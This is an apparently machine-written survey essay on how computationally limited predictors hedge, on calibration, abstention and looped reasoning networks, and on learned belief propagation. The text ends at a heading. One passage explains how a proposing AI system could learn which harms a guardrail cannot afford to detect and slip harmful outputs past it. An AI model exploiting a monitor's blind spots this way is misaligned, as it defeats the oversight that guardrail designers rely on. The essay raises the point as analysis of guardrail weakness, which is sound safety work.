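About half of all thousand-digit numbers have an even number of prime factors. A predictor that can't factor them and always answers 0.5 has a log loss of 1 bit per query (using logarithms to base 2). A predictor that guesses and gives its guess a probability of 0.9 loses 0.15 bits when it is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong. Since it is right half the time, its average loss is 1.74 bits. At a probability of 0.99, the average rises to 3.33 bits, so answering 0.5 gives the lowest average loss.

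Many hard queries come with a cheap clue that is right more often than chance. The best report is then the clue's success rate.

| How often the best affordable method is right | Log loss when reporting that rate | Saving compared with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

All the predictors in the table are calibrated, meaning that among the statements to which a predictor gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are true. Calibration differs from accuracy, and neither determines the loss. Suppose one method is right on 60% of queries but gives no indication of which ones. Another solves 20% of them completely and answers 0.5 on the rest, so it would also be right 60% of the time if it had to choose. Both are calibrated, but the second saves 0.2 bits per query and the first only 0.03.

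### Missing evidence and missing computation

A probability of 0.5 can also mean that the evidence is missing. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, only an observation can help, but if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we could find out by thinking.

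Standard probability theory allows only the first kind of doubt. If a statement follows from arithmetic, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

A predictor that hedges on such questions has to break the rules of probability somewhere. Let f be a one-way function that gives a different output for every string of 100 bits, and let s be a random string of that length. The prior probability of s is 2^-100, and the probability of f(s) given s is 1. Given f(s), a predictor that can't invert f might spread its posterior evenly over all the strings, so that the correct one also gets 2^-100. By Bayes' theorem, the prior times the likelihood, divided by this posterior, should equal the overall probability of f(s), which is 2^-100, but it equals 1. *From Entropy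 to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no efficient model can both correctly predict such a function's output from its input and satisfy Bayes' theorem. The consistency penalties that Mishra and colleagues used could expose such a hedge, but training could not remove the inconsistency without making the model worse at predicting f(s) from s.

### When it pays to compute further

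The average gain from computing further is the fraction of queries it helps with multiplied by the loss it saves on each. If a longer computation saves 1 bit on each hard query, the average gain is 0.01 bits when 1% of queries are hard and 0.2 bits when 20% are. If it only raises the success rate on those queries from 50% to 60%, the average gain is less than 0.006 bits even when 20% of queries are hard.

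Hedging is stable if further computation is impossible within the network's limits, useless because the evidence really is missing, or too costly. In a network of fixed size, the cost is the loss that the same layers and weights could have saved on other queries. Otherwise the hedge is unstable, since a network that computed the answer would have a lower average loss. (Whether training finds that network is a separate question.)

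Finzi and colleagues score a predictor by the length of its program plus its total log loss on a dataset, both in bits, and allow only programs that finish within a time limit. If 1% of a million queries are hard, a routine that cuts the loss by 1 bit on each hard query saves 10,000 bits. Adding it is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 10,000 bits to write down and still fits in the time limit. If 20% of the queries were hard, the routine could take up to 200,000 bits. Ordinary training doesn't penalize program length this way, but a network's limited size has a similar effect.

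Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own previous state and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps from a starting row of 64 cells. They quickly learned to do this for rule 15, which produces repetitive patterns, but made no progress on rule 30, which is chaotic. An ordinary program needs only 3,072 cell updates to find the answer, so the models' failure doesn't show that the query is hard for a computer. In another experiment, a transformer learned to predict eight steps of rule 30 almost perfectly.

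For Rule 54, a cellular automaton that produces a mixture of order and disorder, hedging worked better only when compute was limited. One model predicted the final row directly, and another first wrote out the rows in between. With little compute, the direct model had the better total score because it learned approximate rules for how recurring patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of compute, the model that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to simulate every step.

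### Information that a limited predictor can use

In Shannon's information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about its contents as the plain text does, if the ciphertext determines the contents. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) instead measures information relative to a family of allowed predictors. Usable information is the lowest average log loss the family can reach without the input, minus the lowest it can reach with the input. If no predictor in the family can break the cipher, the loss on one encrypted bit is 1 bit with or without the message, so the message contains no usable information. After decryption, the loss with the message falls to zero and the usable information is 1 bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, although no processing of a message can increase its Shannon information about the contents.

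*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version of usable information for single queries, which can be negative. If reading the input lowers the probability a predictor gives to the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.4, the usable information on that query is −0.32 bits. Using a clue that helps on average may therefore make a predictor do worse on some queries.

Finzi and colleagues extend this approach to separate what looks random to a limited predictor from what that predictor can learn. Their clearest case is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, the string has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy. But an efficient predictor without the seed can't get its loss much below a million bits, and it has almost no structure to learn. It can do no better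 than answer 0.5 for every bit. Like the other hard posteriors built from one-way functions, this example requires that such functions exist.

### Prices that efficient traders can't exploit

Logical induction is a theory of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a program can generate in polynomial time earns unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

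A market might sell shares that pay $1 if a certain digit of π is a 7, for digits so far out that no efficient program can predict them. If the market kept charging 50 cents for these shares, a trader could sell one for each new digit, pay out $1 about one time in ten, and make an average profit of 40 cents a share. At 10 cents, this trader would break even. But a trader that could compute the digits efficiently would buy only the winning shares and make 90 cents on each. The 10% probability is therefore stable only as long as no trader can compute the digits efficiently.

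A logical inductor must also learn any patterns that take little computation to find. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. The inductor eventually gives a probability near 1 to "the output will be 0, 1 or 2" for each new input, long before the program would finish running. It can still divide that probability among the three values.

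Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices, but it requires a lot of computation. Each day it combines the trades of a growing list of programs and tries possible prices until it finds some at which those trades can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The theory describes good hedges, but its algorithm finds them by generating and testing candidates, so the theory offers no evidence that a single pass could produce them.

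### Calibration within groups

Other theories set weaker requirements, which a predictor can meet with less computation. A predictor can be calibrated overall but not within groups. For example, if 90% of the medical statements and only 50% of the legal statements that it rates at 70% are true, the errors may cancel. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration in every sufficiently large group that a chosen class of tests can pick out. If the class contains only tests that take little computation, the predictor has to use every clue those tests can detect but may hedge on everything else.

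Outcome indistinguishability, which Kim, Reingold and Rothblum developed in 2021 with Cynthia Dwork and Gal Yona, expresses the same idea through simulation. A predictor passes if no test in the class can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using its predicted probabilities. For the parity of the number of prime factors, a prediction of 0.5 passes every efficient test if no efficient method can do better than guessing, but it would fail a test that could factor the numbers.

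One procedure for building such predictors starts with 0.5 for every query, finds a group in which outcomes differ from predictions on average, shifts that group's predictions toward the outcomes, and repeats. Let ε be the group's share of all queries times the average discrepancy within it. Shifting the group's predictions by ε lowers the average squared error by at least ε². The squared error starts at 0.25 and can't fall below zero, so if ε is at least 0.01 each time, there can be at most 2,500 corrections. This bound doesn't depend on how hard the queries are. The search for groups happens in training, and the finished predictor only has to apply the corrections.

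### Are language models calibrated on questions they can't work out?

School math problems are a good test because the question contains everything needed to find the answer. If a model has to answer at once and gets it wrong, it lacked computation or skill, not evidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers and grouped those with the same meaning. They used the largest group's share as the model's confidence and compared it with how often the most common answer was right.

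Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered immediately, even on competition-level mathematics. Models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as far larger ones. The log loss argument predicts this, since a weak model can be calibrated by spreading its answers widely.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by proving that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of its confidence levels would lower its log loss. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its loss by about 0.03 bits per question. They argue that pretraining should make such easy improvements if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. To test this condition, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5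 models to predict that distribution directly. The models whose add-ons predicted it best were also the best calibrated.

Written reasoning was an exception, because the extra computation improved the base models' answers but worsened their calibration. On school math, their most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but their confidence in it was much lower. Models trained further on human preferences were often overconfident. In one family, the preference-trained version was much worse calibrated than the base model or a version trained only to imitate example responses. Neither result contradicts the log loss argument, but both limit what it implies for the chatbots people use.

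The tests also measure calibration averaged over a dataset, which can hide errors on particular kinds of question. Correlated queries make even the average hard to interpret. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a billion statements that all depend on whether one distant digit of π is even. A careful reasoner gives each statement 50%, but they turn out to be all true or all false, so the reasoner looks badly calibrated. The same could happen to a predictor if many queries depended on the same uncomputed fact.

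### Abstaining when the computation runs out

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that in some areas of mathematics no program can answer every question correctly, so a program that must always answer will sometimes be wrong. A program that may abstain can avoid errors, but perhaps only by answering far fewer questions. Abstaining can still be worthwhile in practice. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that letting models abstain when their confidence was low greatly reduced errors on scientific questions, while the models still answered a moderate share of them.

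In their 2026 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose using the predictor's entropy to detect insufficient computation. Entropy is the expected log loss if the predictor's probability is correct. For a yes/no question, it is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. High entropy could equally well result from missing evidence, so their proposal concerns questions about the posterior itself, which the data and the prior completely determine.

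Asking whether the posterior probability is above 0.6 separates two cases in which a predictor might answer 0.5. For an unseen fair coin, the posterior is 0.5, so the predictor can confidently say no, with an entropy of zero. For the parity of an integer's number of prime factors, the posterior is either 0 or 1. If the predictor can't tell which, it gives a probability of 0.5 that the posterior is above 0.6, with an entropy of 1 bit. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this uncertainty to future work, and recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large and safety is at stake.

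Missing evidence calls for a different response, because more computation wouldn't help. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) studies problems with missing premises, which models tend to invent with confidence. After training, a model kept higher entropy on these problems and abstained more readily. It could also have asked for the missing premise, though asking wouldn't help a predictor that already has all the facts.

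Entropy can fail as a warning in both cases. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has low entropy, so *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines entropy with a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether its answer is correct. Entropy can also be low when harm is rare. Suppose that 2% of a group of similar-looking programs are harmful, and that only an analysis requiring far more computation could show which. A calibrated predictor gives each program a 2% probability of harm. The entropy of that answer is only 0.14 bits, even though the predictor can't distinguish the harmful programs from the rest. Asking it whether the analysis would put the posterior above 0.6 doesn't help, since it would again give a probability of 2%.

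This matters for a guardrail, a predictor used to decide whether to release or block another system's output. Bengio and colleagues propose blocking an output if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by at least a set threshold. Suppose the guardrail evaluates 1,000 of these programs, and each has a 0.1% probability of harm if withheld. Releasing a program raises the log-odds by 3.0, using natural logarithms. With a threshold below that, the guardrail blocks all 1,000, including the 980 harmless ones. With a higher threshold, it releases all of them, including the 20 harmful ones. No threshold separates the two groups, because every program gets the same hedged probability.

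Blocking everything is safe only if nothing bad happens while the system waits. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes this, and that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. For example, a guardrail on a medical system could do harm by withholding a treatment. Their safety theorem also excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little computation. Such mistakes could become much more common if the system proposing the programs learned which kinds of harm take a lot of computation to detect. Its proposals might then be harmful far more than 2% of the time, while the guardrail's estimate stayed at 2%.

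## Whether training on multi-step queries produces repeated refinement

A network that hedges on a query it has the capacity to work out has a higher loss than necessary, but training may never find the longer computation. The fifth premise is that training does find it wherever the architecture allows. For this to happen, enough of the training queries must take several steps to answer, and the architecture must be able to run more steps on them. Gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time, must also be able to reach the step-by-step solution without settling on another way of answering.

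### Ways to spend more steps

Networks can get their steps from several sources.

- In an ordinary stack, each group of layers can perform one round of updating. Because the layers don't share weights, the network has to learn the same update again for every round.
- A looped network reuses its layers. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* describes the standard design (2026): a first group of layers encodes the text, a middle block runs several times, and a last group produces the prediction. Some versions add learned halting, or adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves introduced in 2016. After each round, a small extra output determines whether to run another.
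- A chain of thought passes intermediate results on as written text, and latent recurrence passes them on as internal numbers.
- In gradient-based refinement, ordinary code measures how badly the current estimate fits the evidence, and the network uses that measurement to correct the estimate.

### Guess, measure the error, update, repeat

Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, used gradient-based refinement to narrow the amortization gap. Their method has four steps.

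1. Start with a guess at the posterior, which can be the same for every query.
2. Measure two errors: how far the guess is from explaining the data, and how far it has moved from the prior. Together these determine the gradient, the direction in which to change the guess.
3. Give the errors or the gradient, along with the current guess, to a network that outputs a better guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

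Suppose an unknown number has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement with noise of variance 1 gives 2. The correct posterior mean is 1. A guess of 0 is 2 away from the measurement and 0 away from the prior mean, so the gradient is 2. An optimizer that moves by a quarter of the gradient goes to 0.5. That guess is 1.5 away from the measurement and 0.5 away from the prior mean, so the gradient falls to 1, and the next two guesses are 0.75 and 0.875. A network that had learned to move by half the gradient would reach 1 in a single update. In more complicated models, no single step size works everywhere, so the network has to learn which one to use where.

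An ordinary one-pass inference network is roughly the case with one update. Marino and colleagues found that more updates helped. On images of handwritten digits, a network trained with 16 updates converged faster and to better estimates than conventional optimizers, and it remained stable over hundreds of updates. The improvement over one-pass networks was small for digits (a loss of 83.84 nats per image instead of 84.14) but larger for news articles, where perplexity fell from 323 to 285.

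So a network can learn to refine an estimate when its designers supply both the loop and the error signal. A looped network may also be able to produce the error signal itself. *Loop-μP* (2026) cites a proof that the best looped transformer of a simplified, linear kind solves linear regression from examples in its input by performing several steps of gradient descent. This task is a posterior-like query. However, a proof about the best weights doesn't guarantee that training a full transformer finds them.

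### Shortcuts

Training can also produce a network that skips the steps. In 2023, Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied such shortcuts in transformers that simulate automata, which are systems with a finite number of states where each input changes the state by a fixed rule. They proved that a transformer can simulate any automaton over T inputs by combining inputs in parallel, using a number of layers that grows only like log T. For many automata, a constant number of layers is enough at any length. These include the ring of 60 positions but not the shuffled cards. In their experiments, shallow transformers learned accurate shortcuts for many automata, but these often failed on inputs unlike the training data.

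The parity task is to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A step-by-step solution keeps one bit and flips it at every 1. A shortcut counts the ones in parallel and looks up whether the count is odd. If the training strings have at most ten digits, nothing in training determines what the lookup should return for a count of 23. The flipping rule is the same at every length, so it can also work on longer strings.

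Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, changed which solution a model learned by adding connections from the higher layers at one token to the lower layers at a later one. On parity with strings of up to 70 digits, Qwen 3 1.7B reached only 53.8% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, barely better than guessing, and 100% with the connections. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on strings of at most ten digits, the version with connections was perfect up to 30 digits, while the accuracy of the ordinary version fell. Parity doesn't require depth that grows with the length of the string, so the ordinary models failed to learn a solution that their depth allowed. Extra recurrence can also make learning harder. With strong connections between tokens eight positions apart, a smaller Llama model reached only 51% on parity, compared with 93% without any connections.

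Step-by-step solutions can fail on longer inputs too. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track a changing state if the training examples show every intermediate state. If exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, the learned method extends to much longer problems. When many actions have the same effect on a given state, as when the network follows one card through shuffles of the whole row, attention spreads over irrelevant entries and the method extends only by a constant factor. Each round of training the network on its own longer solutions doubled the length it could handle.

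### Cellular automata with an unknown rule

A network can't store a shortcut for a rule it has never seen. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) uses this idea in a test with cellular automata, in rows of 20 cells. A random rule sets each cell based on its own previous state and those of the two cells on each side. There are about 4.3 billion such rules, and the test used only rules that did not appear in training. The network saw ten successive rows and had to infer the rule and predict the row one to four steps ahead.

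A four-layer transformer predicted one step ahead correctly 95% of the time, two steps 40% of the time, and three or four steps less than 25% of the time. Adding layers improved three-step predictions up to about 12 layers, but four-step predictions were still poor with 16. Making the layers wider hardly helped. Finzi and colleagues' transformer predicted further ahead, but it handled only a single known rule, so its weights could encode the rule's combined effect over several steps.

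The researchers then gave the four-layer network ways to compute for longer. Learned halting improved its two-step predictions but not its three- or four-step ones, so it added about one useful step. With reinforcement learning, the network succeeded at three steps. It could write intermediate tokens but was rewarded only for the accuracy of its final row. A network trained on examples with every intermediate row written out was right more than 90% of the time even at four steps.

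The queries in this test clearly needed several steps and the loop allowed extra rounds, but the trained network made little use of the extra rounds. The fifth premise is therefore too strong. The results suggest that what training rewards at intermediate steps matters as much as whether the architecture can iterate.

### Small networks that solve puzzles in a loop

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is trained on its intermediate answers as well as its final one. It has 27 million parameters and two modules, one of which updates more often than the other. The network works on each puzzle in up to 16 segments, each a short series of updates. During training, a loss is applied to its answer after every segment, and the next segment starts from the current internal state. This trains the network to improve its answer in each segment from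 wherever the previous one stopped. With 1,000 training puzzles, HRM solved 55% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified this design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). A single two-layer network repeatedly updates a list of working numbers, then uses them to revise its current answer. TRM solved 87.4% of the same Sudokus with 5 million parameters. Each version below changes one part of TRM.

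| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Full version | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the working numbers and the answer | 82.4% |
| Four layers with fewer loops | 79.5% |
| Far fewer updates in each segment | 73.7% |
| Gradients through only the last step of each module | 56.5% |

Reusing two layers more often worked better than adding layers, but the largest drop in accuracy came from changing how gradients passed through the loop. Jolicoeur-Martineau also cites the ARC Prize Foundation's analysis of HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of grids. Scoring the answer after repeated segments instead of one raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. Replacing an ordinary network with the two-module recursion raised it only from 35.7% to 39%.

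*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) likewise found that looping mattered rather than the hierarchy. Simpler transformers with one looped state did about as well as HRM on Sudoku, and their answers improved over 16 rounds. Networks of similar size that didn't refine their answers in a loop got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong.

### A loop that training fails to use

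In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained these models under matched conditions. They also tested the Universal Reasoning Model (URM), another small looped network, and their own 13.6-million-parameter model, which limits how much each round can change the internal state.

One task uses the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, and each query specifies how many steps to run. In another, the network has to fill in missing arithmetic operators, for example in (3 ? 4) ? 5 = 35. The longest expressions have 16,384 possible combinations of operators. The table gives the percentage of answers that were completely correct.

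| Task | No loop | HRM | TRM | URM | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 18.3 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| Shortest path through a maze | 8.0 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 84.7 |
| Game of Life | 8.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
| Missing operators, results in the training range | 78.5 | 92.0 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 96.3 |
| Missing operators, larger results | 7.5 | 13.8 | 36.2 | 28.5 | 71.2 |

On Sudoku and mazes, every looped model did far better than the network without a loop. But on the Game of Life, HRM and TRM did slightly worse than that network, even though the task is to apply one rule repeatedly. Both models had a loop and were trained on multi-step queries, but they didn't learn the solution.

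Small changes to training could also determine whether the solution carried over to new cases. In one experiment on the missing operators, Shakhvalieva and colleagues kept the architecture and the number of rounds the same and changed only which late rounds received gradients. One setting gave 99.6% accuracy in the training range but 17.9% on larger results. The setting they adopted gave the 96.3% and 71.2% in the table, so selecting on training-range accuracy alone would have favored the network that generalized far worse.

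### Whether steps rise with difficulty

A network that had learned an open-ended procedure should use more steps on harder queries, and running it for longer should help. The puzzle networks provide little evidence that harder queries get more steps. HRM's halting mechanism saves time during training, but in the standard tests HRM and TRM run all 16 segments on every puzzle. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also switched halting off for their main comparison. The number of useful segments does vary by task. Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's maze solutions largely settled after the first update of the slower module, while its Sudoku solutions kept improving.

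When Shakhvalieva and colleagues ran their model for more rounds than it had used in training, accuracy rose most on Sudoku and the missing-operators task, and rose little on the Game of Life, mazes and ARC-AGI.

In language models, extra loops tend to stop helping near the training range. *Parcae* (2026) reports that when looped models of four sizes were run for up to twice their average number of training loops, the gains levelled off near that average. *Mimir* (2026) describes a language model with two looped modules, like HRM. Varying the number of updates to one module gradually worsened the model's answers, but varying the number of cycles of the other made the model fail, even when the total depth stayed the same. These cycles seem closer to a fixed sequence of specialized stages that share weights than to repeats of the same small improvement to an estimate, because one more such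 repeat should do little harm. Training can reduce this dependence on the number of loops. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) mentions a method that stops after a random number of loops during training, which improves performance at depths the model hasn't seen.

Language models also gain little from looping on most text. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added loops to a pretrained Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, following two earlier designs, Ouro and Huginn. In the Ouro version, a second pass left the loss almost unchanged on 52% of tokens, raised it on 22%, and lowered it on only about a quarter. At equal compute, both looped versions were less accurate than the original Qwen3 design on competition mathematics.

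In the TaH2 model, a small network decides for each token whether to run another pass. It is trained on measurements of whether one more pass would lower the loss. With at most two passes per token, TaH2 averaged 40.6% on ten benchmarks, using 1.21 times the compute per token of the unlooped model, which scored 37.7%. A version that made two passes on every token scored 39.4%, using 1.99 times the unlooped model's compute. Another TaH2 model, trained with up to eight passes, reached 42.5%.

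This is good evidence that a network can learn to spend more steps where they help. But the designers trained it to do so with an explicit signal, and the gains from more passes came from separately trained models, not from running one model past its training limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops too, but these measurements come from much smaller models.

### Easy queries in the training mix

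*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows that training only on the hardest queries can prevent iteration. In the paper's basic task, the input lists the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order and names a starting point. The network has to name the end of the chain that contains that point. It may write a series of points before answering, but it receives a reward only if the final answer is right.

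At first, the network moves forward along the chain slightly more often than backward, and sometimes it jumps to a distant point or to the other chain. After a jump, it is about equally likely to reach either end. If one step in ten is a jump, a three-step walk avoids jumps 73% of the time, so moving forward more often noticeably raises the reward. A 100-step walk avoids them about once in 38,000 attempts, so the final reward carries almost no information about whether individual steps were good.

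Ran-Milo and colleagues proved two results about a simplified one-layer transformer that starts with a slight preference for moving forward. If a fixed share of the training examples start within a few steps of the end of the chain, the network learns to follow the chain in time polynomial in the chain's length, and the method it learns works from any starting point. The proof also requires the remaining examples to be sufficiently hard, though this seems unnecessary in practice. But if every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the network's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

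They found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations and tested it on problems of difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mix from 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Even mix from 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on difficulties 1 to 10 had never trained on a problem as hard as those in the test. Training only on very easy problems also failed. On a version with a single chain of equations, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back from the question and then computed forward, although the reward didn't depend on the method.

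Easy examples also help networks whose iteration is hidden. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM, trained only on extremely hard Sudokus, could fail on a puzzle with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it often reached the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one, remaining stable only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved copies of the puzzles to the training data eliminated these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

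A posterior predictor could receive a suitable mix of easy and hard queries without anyone planning it, because a program that generates simulated patients with one to twenty diseases would produce queries at many levels of difficulty. But if training scores only the final answer to each query, the signal may still be too weak, as it was for He and colleagues' networks.

### One estimate or several candidates

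Repeated computation can refine one estimate, as a numerical solver does, or compare several candidates. Only the second clearly counts as search.

Most of the evidence points to repeated refinement. Marino and colleagues' method revises a single approximate posterior, which may be spread over many hypotheses. Rodrigues and Kang tested what HRM's internal state contains by changing it during a run. On Sudoku, erasing the slower module's state lowered cell accuracy by 6.8 percentage points at the first step and by 26 at the last, as expected if the state accumulates a solution. Replacing it with the state from another puzzle shifted the output towards the other puzzle's clues. They conclude that HRM repeatedly refines one puzzle-specific solution.

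Ren and Liu found that HRM's error, averaged over many puzzles, falls smoothly from one segment to the next, but on an individual puzzle it often stays level for many segments and then suddenly drops to zero. During the plateau, the internal state may stay near a wrong answer that breaks fewer Sudoku rules than similar answers do. It then either jumps to the correct solution or remains trapped. Ren and Liu call this guessing, and such a jump could count as trying a second candidate. But they caution that it would be premature to say HRM minimizes the number of broken rules.

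Search also requires the network to score its candidates and use the scores. Rodrigues and Kang could predict from HRM's internal state, with about 90% accuracy, whether its current Sudoku answer broke any rules. But when they removed the directions in the state that carried this information, performance changed no more than when they removed random directions. So there is no evidence that HRM uses the information in this form to reject an answer. Their tests don't rule out a score spread over many directions, or several candidates held in one state. It is also impossible to tell from the accuracy figures for the missing operators whether a network compares many combinations in parallel.

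The clearest comparison of candidates happened outside the network. Ren and Liu relabelled the digits in each puzzle to make equivalent versions, ran these through HRM at ten stages of its training, and took a majority vote among the runs that halted. Voting and the easier training puzzles together raised accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9%. Voting would probably have helped much less if each run had already compared many candidates effectively.

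## Learned message passing for inference and satisfiability

Belief propagation, the standard algorithm for inference on a graph, refines its estimates over repeated rounds. Researchers have built networks with the same structure, trained them on exact posteriors or logical formulas, and tested how their accuracy depends on the number of rounds. Random formulas are especially useful in these tests because physicists have estimated where they become hard to solve.

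### Belief propagation on a chain of three

Belief propagation, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1982, passes messages between neighbouring nodes. In Gershman and Goodman's hierarchy from earlier, a captain serves under a general, and a lieutenant serves under the captain. The general defects with probability 0.5, and each of the others makes the same choice as his superior with probability 0.7. One informant, who is right 80% of the time, reports that the general has defected. Another, who is right 90% of the time, reports that the lieutenant has stayed loyal. We want the probability that the captain has defected.

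Each message to the captain's node is a pair of numbers, one for "defected" and one for "loyal". The general's node sends 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The lieutenant's node sends 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. Multiplying the messages gives 0.211 for "defected" and 0.251 for "loyal", so the captain has defected with probability 45.7%.

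In the second round, the captain's node passes on to each neighbour what it received from the other. The general's probability of having defected falls from 80% to 75.6%, and the lieutenant's rises from 10% to 11.9%. All three probabilities are now exact. Evidence moves one link per round, so belief propagation on a tree becomes exact after a number of rounds equal to the number of links in the longest path, which is two here.

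Each message leaves out what its recipient sent earlier, so on a tree belief propagation counts no evidence twice. On a graph with loops, it can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose three officers of equal rank all influence one another, and for each pair, acting alike has nine times the weight of acting differently. The only evidence is a report, from an informant who is right 80% of the time, that the first officer has defected. The exact posterior probability that he defected is 80%, since the other two officers add no evidence. Belief propagation converges to 96%, because messages carry the report's influence around the triangle in both directions and back to the first officer, where it is treated as independent confirmation.

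On some graphs the messages never settle, and they may oscillate or diverge, as Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) note in *Equivariant Neural Belief Propagation*. Generalized belief propagation reduces the problem by passing messages between overlapping groups of nodes, so that a small loop can fit inside one group. Its accuracy and the computation it needs depend on the choice of groups, and according to *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs* (2026), there is still no fully automatic rule for choosing them well in general.

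### Learning the update from exact answers

A graph neural network replaces the fixed arithmetic of belief propagation with learned functions. Each node stores a list of numbers. In every round, a small network computes a message for each link, using the link's strength and the numbers at both ends. Each node adds up its incoming messages, and a second small network combines the sum with the node's previous numbers. After the last round, a third network turns each node's numbers into a probability. All nodes and links share the same weights, so a trained network can run on graphs of any size and for any number of rounds. With suitable weights, it could closely imitate belief propagation, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

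Yoon, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models by Graph Neural Networks*, trained graph neural networks on 1,300 models with nine yes-or-no variables each. The models covered 13 kinds of graph, from trees to fully connected ones, with random link strengths. A nine-variable model has only 512 possible states, so a program could compute the exact posteriors to use as targets. The networks ran for ten rounds of message passing.

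Belief propagation was exact on the trees, and the networks were nearly exact. As the number of loops grew, belief propagation became much less accurate, while the networks lost accuracy more slowly. On graphs with 16 variables and many loops, the networks' error was often less than a tenth of belief propagation's. Belief propagation was more accurate on 16-variable graphs with a single loop, and one version of the network did badly on almost fully connected graphs.

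These graphs are small enough to solve exactly, since 16 variables have only 65,536 joint states. The experiment matters because the networks learned an update that also worked on graphs they had never seen. They may have learned how much to discount evidence that returns around a loop, but Yoon and colleagues didn't examine the mechanism. Accuracy fell as graphs became larger and denser, so the update generalized only partly.

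Later work built on this approach. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Intersect Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2022) describes an extension by Fei and Pitkow to interactions among many variables, and a hybrid by Satorras and Welling that combines belief propagation with a graph neural network. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) retrained Yoon and colleagues' network as a baseline. *NSNet* (2022) applies belief propagation and graph neural networks to logical formulas, estimating the share of solutions in which each variable is true, which is the variable's posterior probability given that the formula holds.

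### NeuroSAT

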